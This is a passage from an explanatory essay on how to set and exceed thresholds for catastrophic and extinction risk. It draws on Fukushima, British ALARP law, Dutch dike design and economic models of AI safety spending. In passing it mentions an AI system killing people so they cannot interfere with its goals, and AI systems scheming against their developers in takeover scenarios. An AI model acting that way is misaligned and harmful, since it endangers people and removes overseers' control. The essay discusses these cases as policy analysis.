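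The probability of catastrophe *given* a flaw is much harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. The following results keep the one in a billion figure and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and vary that probability.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Compared with the report's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in a billion | twice as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about 1,000 times as high |
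| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 times as high |

The middle row is Ord and colleagues' own example. Anyone who thinks the danger would probably be negligible even if the safety argument were flawed can use an estimate near the top row, and one of Ord and colleagues' cases gives some support for that. The RHIC, an American accelerator, ran for five years with a safety analysis that treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom then noticed a real flaw that experts had missed, which was that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. But after correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound of two in a billion.

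Ord and colleagues also answer several objections to the method:

- Extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. They agree in general, but almost any correction to one in a billion has to be upwards.
- The method might seem to forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous.
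- Their own argument may be flawed. They say that even a reader who thinks it 90 percent likely to be wrong should raise a calculated one in a billion to about one in ten million. (This uses their example of a corrected risk of one in a million.)

They differ somewhat from Hansson. He doubts that anyone can put meaningful numbers on errors of theory, while they think even crude estimates improve the decision. The formula is useful under either view, because it shows which part of the risk a backup reduces. The lifeboats lower $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of mass drowning if the shipbuilder's argument turns out to be wrong, without making the argument itself any sounder.

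This gives the economist a stopping rule. Suppose the analysis that priced the lifeboats at $1,000 million per life assumed a one in a billion chance of sinking. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, they save 10,000 times as many lives on average, and the price falls to about $100,000 per life. If the first set works nine times in ten, a second set has only a tenth as many deaths left to prevent, so it costs about $1 million per life. A third costs about $10 million. The owner can stop when the money would do more good elsewhere. (This assumes that the sets fail independently, which is often false.)

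Scientists can build the same redundancy into their arguments. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons why black holes from the LHC would be harmless. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that dense matter would have trapped. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the combination was much stronger than any one of the three, but they wanted further work before CERN relied on it.

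Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters mainly for very low probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that the correction might change 10 percent only to 10.001 percent. It therefore adds little to the estimates of AI researchers, whose median probability of catastrophe was 5 percent. But anyone who claims that a treaty or a technique would cut the probability of extinction to one in a million needs an argument with an exceptionally small chance of being wrong, or a backup in case it is.

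### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg set out what such backups could be in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They describe three layers that a threat has to get through before it kills everyone:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. For a pandemic, this could mean keeping dangerous viruses from escaping from laboratories.
- Response stops it from becoming a global catastrophe, for example by detecting an outbreak early and containing it.
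- Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Isolated communities and stores of food could allow some people to survive and rebuild.

Let $c$ be the probability that the threat gets past prevention, $g$ the probability that it then gets past response, and $e$ the probability that it finally gets past resilience. The probability of extinction from this threat is

$$p = c \times g \times e.$$

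The formula resembles the one for survival stories because extinction again requires every protection to fail. For example, if a pandemic has a 10 percent chance of starting, a 20 percent chance of then going global and a 5 percent chance of then killing everyone, $p$ is 0.1 percent.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves $p$, but equal cuts in percentage points have different effects. In the example, taking 5 points off the chance of starting halves $p$, taking 5 points off the chance of going global reduces $p$ by a quarter, and taking 5 points off the last probability reduces $p$ to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times with their budget.

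Sometimes a layer is not worth strengthening. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so $g$ is close to 100 percent and very hard to reduce. Planners should instead spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, and on ways of growing food after an impact.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers when each has a decent chance of stopping a threat, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out. Suppose the first halving in each layer costs $1 million and the second costs $2 million. With $3 million, a planner could halve $c$ twice and cut the risk to a quarter, or halve $c$, $g$ and $e$ once each and cut it to an eighth.

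Cotton-Barratt and colleagues endorse defence in depth less strongly than the title of their paper might suggest. They say it tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large. If the first halving of risk through resilience cost $4 million, for example, the planner with $3 million should spend nothing on resilience. They also leave out how the layers affect each other. In their example, travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research into a treatment, so a stronger response would weaken resilience.

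Their case for spreading money across several layers would hold even if planners knew every probability exactly, whereas Hansson wants lifeboats because the calculation may be wrong. The two arguments support each other, since planners seldom know $c$, $g$ or $e$ with much confidence.

Resilience is especially useful against unforeseen threats, because people can prepare to survive a disaster without knowing its cause. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, applies engineering safety to such threats. He treats the size of the human population and its spread across the planet as a kind of safety factor. He proposes underground refuges as a further barrier. They would be isolated and self-sufficient, and they would be occupied at all times because people who entered only after an alarm could bring in a dormant infection. He thinks refuges would offer much of the protection of a Moon colony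 at a fraction of the cost. His rough and optimistic estimate for a Moon colony of 80 people is $700 billion.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that refuges would add little to the protection that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide. They also warn that resilience may be weaker against a deliberate adversary, which could anticipate survival plans and defeat them. One of their examples is an AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals.

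### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The station's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres, the highest it expected after a reassessment in 2002. *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), written for Japan's parliament, gives the water's height as 14 metres. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) from a separate government inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, gives it as more than 15 metres above the reference sea level.

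The earthquake had already cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The tsunami then destroyed the emergency diesel generators, the seawater cooling pumps and the electrical wiring that served several reactors. Without power, workers could not cool the reactors in time. Three reactor cores suffered damage, hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings, and more than 110,000 people left their homes.

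A simple safety factor might not have saved the plant. Defences at twice TEPCO's estimate would have stood at 11.4 metres, still well below the water. A different kind of barrier, an air-cooled emergency generator, did better. It did not depend on the seawater pumps, and it kept supplying Unit 6. The other backups suffered a common-cause failure because the same wave reached them all.

The lesson of Fukushima may seem clear only in hindsight. Engineers receive many warnings about disasters that never happen, and a company that acted on all of them could not afford to build anything. The pre-2011 tsunami estimate of 5.7 metres came from a recognised method, and critics who now call it reckless are judging it after seeing the actual wave.

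The National Diet of Japan's commission gave evidence against this defence, concluding that the direct causes of the accident were all foreseeable. Since 2006, TEPCO and its regulators had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that one larger than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. The regulator knew that TEPCO had prepared nothing to reduce the danger.

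The commission was also writing after the event, and knowing what a large wave would do is different from knowing that one is likely. But even without predicting the wave, TEPCO could have put some of its generators on higher ground in case the 5.7-metre estimate was wrong.

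## The case for reducing risk without a fixed target

Putting the backup generators on higher ground would have made a meltdown at Fukushima less likely, but the plant would still have carried some risk. Every policy against extinction also leaves some risk. Advocates of risk reduction therefore ask how much a further measure would lower the probability of catastrophe and what it would cost, and they see little use in asking which policy "prevents" it.

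The reader who asked Yudkowsky whether "prevent" meant a 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent chance of extinction had this complaint in mind. People in AI safety, the reader wrote, talk too much about "totally quashing risks rather than reducing them", and this leads them into unproductive reasoning. In the notation used earlier, adding a measure $m$ to a set $S$ lowers the risk by

$$\Delta = r(S) - r(S \cup \{m\}).$$

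A safety measure is worth adding if the reduction in risk is worth more than the measure costs, regardless of the limit $\varepsilon$. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 12 percent. Anyone whose limit is 10 percent would have to call the policy insufficient, and might reject it while looking for a better one. Yet it removes as much risk as a policy that cuts the chance from 8 percent to zero.

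Another reader suggested asking which AI policy would most reduce existential risk from all sources combined. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and worries more about other dangers might answer that governments should speed up AI development, which Yudkowsky's wording doesn't allow as an answer.

### Nuclear war as a yardstick

The reader who proposed the background risk of nuclear war as a standard was still proposing a threshold, because that standard sets $\varepsilon$ equal to another risk.

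Someone still has to estimate that other risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent. The target is 50 times stricter if it is based on the second estimate.

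Even with the number settled, the target has the usual faults of a threshold. If the limit is 5 percent, reducing the risk from 5.1 to 4.9 percent meets the target, but a much larger reduction from 10 to 6 percent does not. The limit would also rise if two nuclear powers came close to war, even though AI would be no safer.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

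The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, explains the test to its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. An operator may refuse a further measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are *grossly* disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An economist would normally reject a measure that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of expected harm, but an inspector might still insist on it. ONR also ignores whether a particular operator can afford the measure.

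For familiar hazards, inspectors usually accept established good practice without a detailed weighing. Novel hazards need a fuller argument because there may be no established practice to follow.

The limits appear in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft that the regulator published for consultation in July 2026.

| Risk per year | Upper limit | Lower limit |
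|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, from all sources | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, from all sources | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of any one person from radiation accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Radiation accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

ONR treats a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable and may shut the plant. An old plant can sometimes keep running if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it later. Between the limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Below the lower limit, inspectors stop asking for improvements because ONR thinks its time is better spent elsewhere, though the operator's legal duty to reduce risk still applies.

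These floors can change. In its consultation paper, ONR (2026) renames them "regulatory focus levels" and says they are not targets for operators. It also raises several of the floors for radiation doses, in one case from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for people living off site. ONR expects to revise the framework again after a government panel reports on what risks are tolerable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, in an independent report for the government, found that many stakeholders wanted a review of how regulators apply ALARP, partly because they disagree about what "reasonably practicable" means.

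ONR did not design these figures for extinction risks. Its most serious class of accident is 100 or more deaths, so the same limit would apply to an accident that killed 100 people and one that killed everyone. The limits on individual risk are easier to apply to extinction. If AI had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone over the next century, spread evenly, each person's risk of dying that way would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is five times the upper limit for the public, even without counting future generations.

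A stricter reading would scale the limit to the number of deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of 100 deaths averages 0.001 deaths a year. For an event that killed 8 billion people, the same average would allow a chance of about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Nobody could show that a risk was that low, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger.

It is also hard to say what sacrifice would be disproportionate. At $10 million a life, a common figure in American policy, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, and a measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. The usual methods would probably give lower values, because this calculation applies an American figure to the whole world. But if everyone who might live in the future counts too, almost no cost is disproportionate, and the test no longer sets a practical limit on spending.

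The sacrifice is also different for humanity, which can't spend more than it produces, whereas a nuclear operator can go bankrupt over a safety measure while everyone else carries on. ONR expects operators to check whether a safety measure creates new risks, and a drastic measure against extinction might create a risk of war or tyranny. "Disproportionate" therefore has no clear meaning for existential risk until someone puts a value on what people would give up.

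### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to answer the title's question without setting a target for the remaining risk. He begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes that 4 percent may not have been the right amount to spend on Covid, so he builds a model.

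In the model, a typical person has income $y$, spends $x$ on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After about ten years humanity faces a single risk of extinction, $\delta(x)$, which falls as spending rises. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(y-x) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V,$$

where $u$ is the benefit from consumption now, $V$ is the value of life after the danger has passed, and $\beta$ discounts that value because it comes later. Spending is at its best level when another dollar of safety would do exactly as much good as another dollar of consumption. At that point

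$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

Here $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, $v$ is about 180. If the risk is 1 percent and $\eta$ is a cautious 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so people should spend nearly 2 percent of GDP on safety.

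For a fuller calculation, Jones needs to assume how quickly spending reduces risk. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

Of that 0.67 percent, no amount of spending can remove 0.5 percentage points, and removing the other 0.17 would cost more than it is worth. The first percent of GDP spent lowers the risk by 0.033 percentage points, but the sixteenth lowers it by only 0.012. On the same assumptions, meeting a limit of 0.6 percent would cost about 23 percent of GDP, and a limit of 0.1 percent would be impossible to meet.

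Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
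| Future people count, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, as the row for 80 percent shows, because less money then does most of the work.

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions, drawing the initial risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs where optimal spending was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

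The zeros come from combining a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. If spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, with the rest of the baseline unchanged, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8 percent to nothing. Nobody has measured how well spending reduces the risk of extinction from AI, and Jones chose the range for this input himself. His results are good evidence that a small risk can justify very large spending, but weak evidence for any particular amount. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he could not say exactly what the right number was.

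The model also assumes that powerful AI will arrive. It covers spending to make AI safer, but not a halt like the one in MIRI's treaty, whose main downside might be the loss of AI's benefits.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures the American government could fund, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade.

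Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at 17 percent or more over the next century. For an American alive today, that means roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then assume that the package lowers the ten-year risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and work out what that would be worth:

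1. The reduction saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even to a voter who cares only about them. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, and less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

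The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weak part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley call the figure a low bar, which the package meets if it would prevent a catastrophe in one out of every 1,000 versions of the coming decade. They do not fully defend the figure, but the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.062 points, or one in 1,600.

Jones's average of 8.1 percent would come to about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States, more than 50 times Shulman and Thornley's $40 billion. The two results are compatible, since Shulman and Thornley never claim that their list contains everything worth buying. But the gap shows how much Jones's result depends on there being useful ways to spend trillions of dollars.

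Some longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, would spend far more because extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley reply that voters would reject the sacrifices this implies. They also argue that the extra money would reduce existential risk only slightly, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further measures would partly duplicate them. In their example, a dangerous pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

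Their claim that the extra money would achieve little is weaker for AI. One of their examples of an extreme longtermist policy is paying researchers to stop work on dangerous technologies, and MIRI thinks only something similar would work. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis might even support such a halt. If it lowered the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, it would save 16.5 million American lives on average. Valued at $10 million each, those lives would be worth $165 trillion before discounting, or nearly six years of American GDP. Whether a drastic policy passes a cost-benefit test depends on how much risk it removes, and MIRI and its critics disagree about that.

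### Futures between good and lost

These calculations mostly count lives saved and do not compare the different futures in which humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that those futures may differ so much that reducing existential risk should not be the only aim, even for people who care most about the long term.

The paper criticises a rule that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Suppose that terrorists could soon build weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make every later society more authoritarian and less diverse, and so 5 percent less valuable. If $V$ is the value of a future without that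 government, the expected values are

$$0.99V \text{ without it, and } 0.95V \text{ with it.}$$

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, although it is the worse choice. Its lower risk adds $0.01V$, but the damage to the surviving future subtracts $0.05V$.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several reasons to expect this:

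- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. But a dictator with permanent power could learn what is valuable and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind.
- Value might have a ceiling, so that a free and happy society of 100 billion people would already be close to the best possible. The paper replies that suffering has no similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously from each other.
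- The best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that any future without them is nearly worthless. The paper takes no firm view on this. But several groups might divide up space between them, and if only some used their share well, the total could fall anywhere between the extremes.

A defender of Maxipok could also say that lesser mistakes fade over thousands of years while extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that AGI could make lesser mistakes permanent too. An AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored backups, so it would never have to drift as human institutions do. The paper considers such permanence at least as likely this century as extinction.

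The replies show that intermediate futures are possible, which is enough to make Maxipok unreliable, but they give little help in estimating how much better one surviving future is than another. The example assumes a 5 percent loss. If the loss were 0.5 percent, the world government would be the better choice, and a real government would struggle to tell the two apart. People who care mainly about those alive today might accept the world government even at a 5 percent loss, because a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average.

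If *Beyond Existential Risk* is right, a policy can meet any limit on existential risk, or even make that risk as low as possible, and still be worse than one that doesn't. The paper proposes paying attention to any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. This is still a threshold, but only for deciding what deserves attention.

### When small improvements are not enough

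Suppose the coastal district has a dike of 3 metres and knows that the sea will reach 5. Raising the dike to 4 metres would achieve nothing. A council that judged each metre separately would never start, and one that celebrated each metre might stop too early. Uncertainty about the sea makes this less of a problem, because any metre might then be the one that keeps the water out. (Working out how far to build beyond the estimate is a calculation of the same kind.)

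Uncertainty does not help with measures that only work together. The dog owner's fence and latch are useless without each other, so an owner who judged them one at a time would buy neither. Scher and colleagues similarly claimed that their treaty's limits on training would eventually fail without limits on research. An advocate of risk reduction can estimate the effect of whole packages rather than single measures, but first has to know which measures belong together. Working that out is much the same task as finding a minimal sufficient set.

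A series of worthwhile improvements can also leave a terrible risk. Three measures that each halve an 80 percent chance of extinction bring it down to 10 percent, which the treaty's drafters call unacceptable. An economist could reply that if a further measure is worth its cost, people should add it, and if none is, calling the result unacceptable changes nothing. This is a good reply if the comparison includes every option, but in practice people often compare ways of carrying on an activity and forget that they could stop it. The upper limit in the British system guards against that by prompting people to consider closure. An AI company that looks only at "marginal risk", the danger its model adds to what is already available, has no similar prompt to consider stopping.

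Estimates of a measure's effect also depend on a model of how catastrophe would happen. The reader who objected to "prevent" seems to accept this, since they estimate the chance of an AI takeover separately for cases where AI systems scheme against their developers, cases where they don't, and cases where a responsible company has a three-year lead. Without such a model, a claim that a measure "cuts the risk by 0.1 points" is no more informative than a bare p(doom).

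## How far to exceed a threshold whose position is unknown

A council that does not know how high the sea will rise can still work out how high to build its dike, provided it can put rough probabilities on the possible heights. Let $x$ be the amount of protection, $c$ the cost of each unit of it, and $L$ the loss from a catastrophe, measured in the same currency. The threshold $T$ is uncertain, and catastrophe happens if $T$ turns out to be greater than $x$. The council wants to minimise the cost of protection plus the expected loss:

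$$cx + L\,P(T > x).$$

This sum is lowest where one more unit of protection costs exactly as much as it saves, which is where

$$L f(x) = c.$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of the threshold, so $f(x)$ is roughly the chance that the threshold lies within the next unit above $x$. The next unit matters only in that case, because the council is already safe if the threshold is lower, and one more unit won't help if it is much higher. Multiplying the chance by $L$ gives the expected loss that the unit prevents. The equation can also hold where the total cost is at its highest, so the planner needs the solution where $f$ is falling and should check that building nothing isn't cheaper. Jones balanced spending on AI safety against consumption in much the same way.

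Protection set at the median estimate of the threshold has an even chance of being too low. Another unit wastes only $c$ if it proves unnecessary and can prevent a loss of $L$ if it is needed, so adding it is worthwhile if $L f(x)$ is still greater than $c$ at the median. This is usually true when $L$ is large.

### A familiar threshold and an unfamiliar one

Suppose each unit of protection costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 10,000. If the threshold has a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best $x$ lies above the mean by

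$$20 \times \sqrt{2\ln\frac{10{,}000}{20\sqrt{2\pi}}} \approx 20 \times 3.25 = 65.$$

The council should therefore build to 165, which leaves a risk of about 0.06 percent.

Now suppose that the council knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 10 and 10,000, and considers each tenfold range (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000) equally likely. Spreading the probability evenly within each range on a logarithmic scale gives a log-uniform distribution, with density $1/(x \ln 1{,}000)$. The best $x$ is then

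$$\frac{10{,}000}{\ln 1{,}000} \approx 1{,}450,$$

and the remaining risk is $\ln(10{,}000/1{,}450)/\ln 1{,}000$, or about 28 percent.

| | Normal threshold | Log-uniform threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median threshold | 100 | 316 |
| Saving from one more unit at the median | 199 | 4.6 |
| Best protection | 165 | 1,450 |
| Safety factor over the median | 1.65 | 4.6 |
| Remaining risk | 0.06% | 28% |
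| Protection plus expected loss | 171 | 4,245 |

With the log-uniform threshold, the council builds far more and is still much less safe. Each doubling of protection removes only about 10 percentage points of risk. Doubling protection from 1,450 units would cost another 1,450 but reduce the expected loss by only about 1,000. To reach the 0.06 percent risk of the normal case, the council would need about 9,960 units, nearly as much as the catastrophe would cost.

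A moderate margin makes people nearly safe only when they know roughly where the threshold is. The best margin depends mainly on how uncertain they are. In the normal case, doubling the standard deviation raises the best margin from 65 to 121, while making the catastrophe ten times as bad raises it only to 78. *Probabilistic Design*, a chapter from a Delft University of Technology engineering textbook, similarly recommends simple safety factors and margins where engineers know the load and the strength precisely, and probabilities where either could vary.

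The 28 percent depends on the value chosen for $L$. If the catastrophe cost more than about 69,000, the best policy would be to build to 10,000, which would remove the risk. For human extinction, $L$ may well be that large compared with the cost of protection. But the council would then be relying on a guess that the threshold is no higher than 10,000.

### The Dutch dikes

On 1 February 1953, a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and broke the dikes in 67 places. The government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission, which asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the new dikes should be. David van Dantzig's *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) set out a method for choosing the height.

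Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to hold back the highest flood on record. But in 1939 the engineer Wemelsfelder used 50 years of tides at Hook of Holland to show that the yearly chance of the water exceeding a given height fell steadily as the height rose, with no sign of a maximum. Van Dantzig's colleagues later estimated that every extra 25 centimetres halved that chance.

Let $p$ be the yearly chance that the water rises above the dike, $V$ the value of everything behind it, $k$ the cost of each extra metre and $\delta$ the interest rate. The best height in van Dantzig's simplest model satisfies

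$$\frac{V}{\delta} \times \alpha p = k.$$

This is $Lf(x)=c$ again. The loss $L$ is $V/\delta$, because the flood could come in any future year. At an interest rate of 2 percent, preventing an expected loss of one guilder every year is worth 50 guilders today. The density $f(x)$ is $\alpha p$, where $\alpha$ (about 2.8 per metre) is the rate at which floods become rarer with height.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example* reproduces the calculation for South Holland with the commission's figures. The land and goods were worth 24.2 billion guilders, each metre of dike height cost 40.1 million, and the interest rate was 1.5 percent after allowing for growth. The best height was 5.83 metres, with a 1 in 125,000 chance of a flood each year. The existing dikes were 3.25 metres high, which meant a flood about every 50 years under the same relation between height and flood chance.

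Van Dantzig had only rough estimates for most of his inputs. When he gave each the least favourable value he considered realistic, and doubled $V$ to allow for human lives and other values, the height came to 6.73 metres. He thought this combination too pessimistic and suggested about 6 metres. Floods become rarer so quickly with added height that large errors in $V$ change the result very little, and doubling $V$ adds only 25 centimetres.

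By the same arithmetic, any price people would accept for a life would barely raise the calculated dike height, and Van Dantzig thought the public would find this emotionally unacceptable. He proposed multiplying $V$ by a factor, which he said the responsible authorities should choose because science could not. He also doubted that the decision should rest on an average, since a country does not face enough comparable disasters for good and bad luck to even out. This doubt is stronger for extinction, which can happen only once.

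Politicians later chose a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year, which on South Holland's curve corresponds to a dike about 80 centimetres lower. The calculation covered only water coming over the top, and this omission mattered far more than the choice of $V$. According to TU Delft, river dikes designed for water levels expected once in 1,250 years often had about a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, because the ground or the dike itself could give way.

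### When difficulty could be anything

Van Dantzig could use decades of tide records, but nobody has comparable records for a problem such as alignment. Owen Cotton-Barratt considered such problems in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, including building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, a problem stays entirely unsolved until people have put a certain amount of resources into it, and then it is completely solved.

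He is interested in cases where people do not know even the order of magnitude of that amount. As a rough test, no tenfold range should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing it. (The log-uniform example narrowly fails this test, with 33 percent in each range, so the uncertainty could easily be worse.) He suggests a log-uniform distribution as a simple approximation. If the plausible range runs from $a$ to $b$, the chance of success after spending $z$ is

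$$\frac{\ln(z/a)}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

Every doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, a pattern known as logarithmic returns. The approximation fails if people know a slow but reliable method. Suppose a known method would certainly work with 100,000 units of effort. The effort needed is then especially likely to be close to that figure, so reaching it raises the chance of success by much more than the formula implies. MIRI's treaty drafters see a worldwide halt in roughly this way, as a demanding measure that they expect to work.

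A problem may also be impossible to solve. Cotton-Barratt says that if a problem has a probability $p$ of being solvable, work on it is worth $p$ times what it would be worth if the problem were certainly solvable. A higher chance that the problem is unsolvable can therefore justify a smaller margin. In the log-uniform example, a 50 percent chance that no amount of protection would suffice halves the best amount, from about 1,450 to 725.

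Someone who relies on a single best estimate will misjudge the value of extra effort. Suppose that the rest of the world will spend 1,000 on a problem and a charity could add 500. If the charity's best estimate of the threshold is 1,200, its contribution looks decisive, and if the estimate is 3,000, it looks useless. If the charity instead treats the threshold as log-uniformly distributed between 10 and 10,000, its contribution has about a 6 percent chance of making the difference. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) warns that people working on AI risk may overestimate their chance of being decisive. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in a comment on the article that people can also underestimate that chance, because a problem that looks hopeless might be easier than they think.

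Logarithmic returns can also arise across a whole field. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that if a field contains many separate problems, with difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of resources should yield about the same total benefit. He excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Work to prevent extinction may be such a field if solving alignment matters more than everything else combined.

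### Safety that has to last

Van Dantzig expected the dikes to sink by about 70 centimetres a century relative to the sea, so without repairs the yearly chance of a flood would rise about sevenfold each century. He therefore assumed regular rebuilding, but Carel Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls his solution "both incomplete and wrong". His solution restores the same flood probability with each rebuilding, although economic growth increases the wealth behind the dike. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) explains that the expected yearly loss should stay within fixed bounds, so the probability of flooding must fall as the country gets richer.

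Risks to humanity's survival also accumulate if every century brings a new danger with its own threshold, because people have to succeed every time. Even the 0.06 percent risk from the normal case, repeated for 1,000 centuries, would leave only a 57 percent chance of survival. If the threshold is instead a single fact about the world, such as how hard it is to align the first superhuman AI, a civilisation that gets past it may stay past it.

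The following table compares three paths.

| Risk per century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | After a million centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 and so on | 86% | 77% | 49% |
| 5%, halving every century | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a constant 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. A risk that starts at 5 percent and halves each century is five times as high at first, but the total risk over all future time is just under 10 percent. Long-term survival is possible only if the risks, added together for ever, come to a finite sum. Falling risk is not always enough. On the middle path, the risk keeps falling but the sum has no limit, so survival eventually becomes as unlikely as anyone cares to name. (It takes so long that people who care only about the next 10,000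 years could reasonably ignore the difference.)

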